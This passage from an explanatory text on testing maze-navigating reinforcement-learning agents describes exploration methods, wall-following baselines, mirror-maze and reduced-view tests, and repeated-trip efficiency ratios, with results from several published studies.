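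The explorer could not be used alone to find the cheese, because it learned to avoid the cheese to keep the episode from ending. Zisselman and colleagues therefore combined it with ten agents trained to find the cheese. When enough of the ten agreed on a move (six, in the maze game), the combined system made that move. Otherwise, the explorer chose the moves for a random number of steps, to try to reach a place where enough of the ten would agree.

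| Method | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|
| A single PPO agent | 56% |
| Ten agents, with random moves when they disagree | 62% |
| Ten agents, with the explorer when they disagree | 82–83% |

Using the explorer instead of random moves added about 20 percentage points. In Heist, where Keshari's agents did no better than chance on new layouts, the combined system solved 74% of new levels and a single PPO agent solved 24%. These gains came mostly from better searching in places where the cheese-seeking agents were uncertain which action to take. A rise in held-out success therefore does not prove that an agent has become better at planning routes, though searching is not a sign that training has failed.

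Exploration can also help during training, by teaching an agent about places that its usual route would miss. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and in a different corner at test time, with the goal in the same place. It learned a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. One version usually took the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. The other took the action with the highest value of

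Q(s, a) + c√(log t ÷ N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried.

Both versions soon found the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs, the version with the bonus also reliably took the best route from the new corner, while the other did worse and varied much more. Training return was equally good for both, so it could not have predicted this difference. By exploring more, the version with the bonus had learned useful facts about squares that it did not need in training.

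The benefit is less consistent in larger environments. The method in *Explore-Go* begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, so that the agent starts learning from a wider range of situations. It appeared to improve test performance in three of ProcGen's 16 games and reduce it slightly in two.

### Sorting layouts by their structure

For the left-hand rule, the useful comparisons are easy to list:

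| Kind of maze | Left-hand rule | Agent that sees the maze and plans a route |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, long time limit | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Loop-free, limit just above the shortest route | Often fails | Succeeds |
| Goal off the followed wall | Fails at any limit | Succeeds |
| Mirror image of a loop-free maze | May take far more or fewer steps | Takes the same number of steps |

Mazes of different kinds should be similar in size and in the length of the shortest route, because otherwise difficulty could explain the results. One way to do this is to start with a loop-free maze and remove a few pieces of wall so that the goal is no longer beside the outer wall or anything attached to it. Removing walls can't make the shortest route longer, so an agent that plans well should do at least as well as before. A strict wall follower that starts at the outer wall will now fail.

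Mirror images reveal the left-hand rule because it goes round a mirrored maze in the opposite direction. Suppose a full circuit of a 100-cell maze takes 198 moves, and the goal is in a dead end, which the circuit visits only once. If the rule reaches the goal after 10 moves in the original maze, it takes 198 − 10 = 188 in the mirrored one. The shortest route is the same length in both.

### Running the routine as a script

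The most direct check is to write the suspected routine as a program and run it on the same layouts with the same time limit as the agent. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun. The program also provides a baseline for the agent's efficiency, as the Bug algorithm did for the blind agents.

The comparison should cover individual layouts as well as averages. Suppose a script that follows the left-hand wall and two trained agents each solve 80 of 100 mazes. The first agent solves 78 of the 80 mazes that the script solves and 2 of the 20 that it fails. The second solves 64 of those 80 and 16 of those 20. Only the first agent's results look like wall following.

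A script can also test claims that an agent plans its routes. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes agents that see the whole maze as they move through it, including doors that can open and close. The paper treats successful and efficient navigation as a sign of planning, because simple heuristics would not reach the goal quickly. This argument is sensible if the agent is faster than a good heuristic in the same mazes, and running that heuristic would show by how much.

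### Removing what the agent sees

If an agent performs just as well when it can see only the adjacent tiles, it was not relying on a wider view. A fall in performance is harder to interpret, because the unfamiliar input may have disrupted an agent that did not need the missing information. Training new agents with the reduced view avoids that problem, although they may learn a different method from the original agent's.

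Zisselman and colleagues trained agents this way in 128 ProcGen mazes, hiding the walls and the goal so that each agent saw only its own position. The agents had a memory and could find walls by trying to move. They solved about 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. They had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from their first few moves and then follow a memorised route. A script that followed the walls would have solved the new mazes too, given enough time. The agents had not learned even that narrow routine, so an agent's failure to generalise does not show that it learned a search routine instead of the intended skill.

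### Measuring the second trip

Path efficiency is most informative when the agent has had a chance to learn the way. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, therefore gave agents repeated trips. Each time an agent reached the goal, it restarted elsewhere in the same maze, with the goal unmoved. They compared the first trip with later ones:

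time taken to find the goal first ÷ average time for later trips

A ratio well above 1 means the agent is using what it learned on the first trip. On 100 new mazes, the ratio showed no measurable use of a map, even for agents that had trained on 1,000 mazes. Yet average reward on those mazes rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100. Dhiman and colleagues think the agents had learned a better general way of exploring, and that 100 training mazes were enough for them to learn it.

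Another test used two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. Agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, no better than chance. The second result had an error of 35 percentage points, so it is weak evidence by itself. The agents were trained with an older method, and their results are not a guide to what current agents can do, but the test design is still useful.

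Success rates reported by maze size can hide inefficient travel. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained an agent in mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells. In mazes of 21 × 21 cells, the agent found more than 90% of targets within 4,500 steps. It still performed much worse than an agent that always knew its exact position and the best direction to take.

Near-perfect efficiency rules out blindly following the walls. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained a sighted agent for 2.5 billion steps, after which it failed only about one episode in 1,000 in new buildings. Its paths were within 3% of the shortest possible, so it made almost no wrong turns and did almost no exploring. It had no map, so it must have guessed the way well. The researchers hypothesise that it had learned regularities in the floor plans of homes and offices. Relying on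 these regularities is useful in ordinary buildings but could fail in one with an unusual plan, and a test set of ordinary homes would not reveal this weakness.
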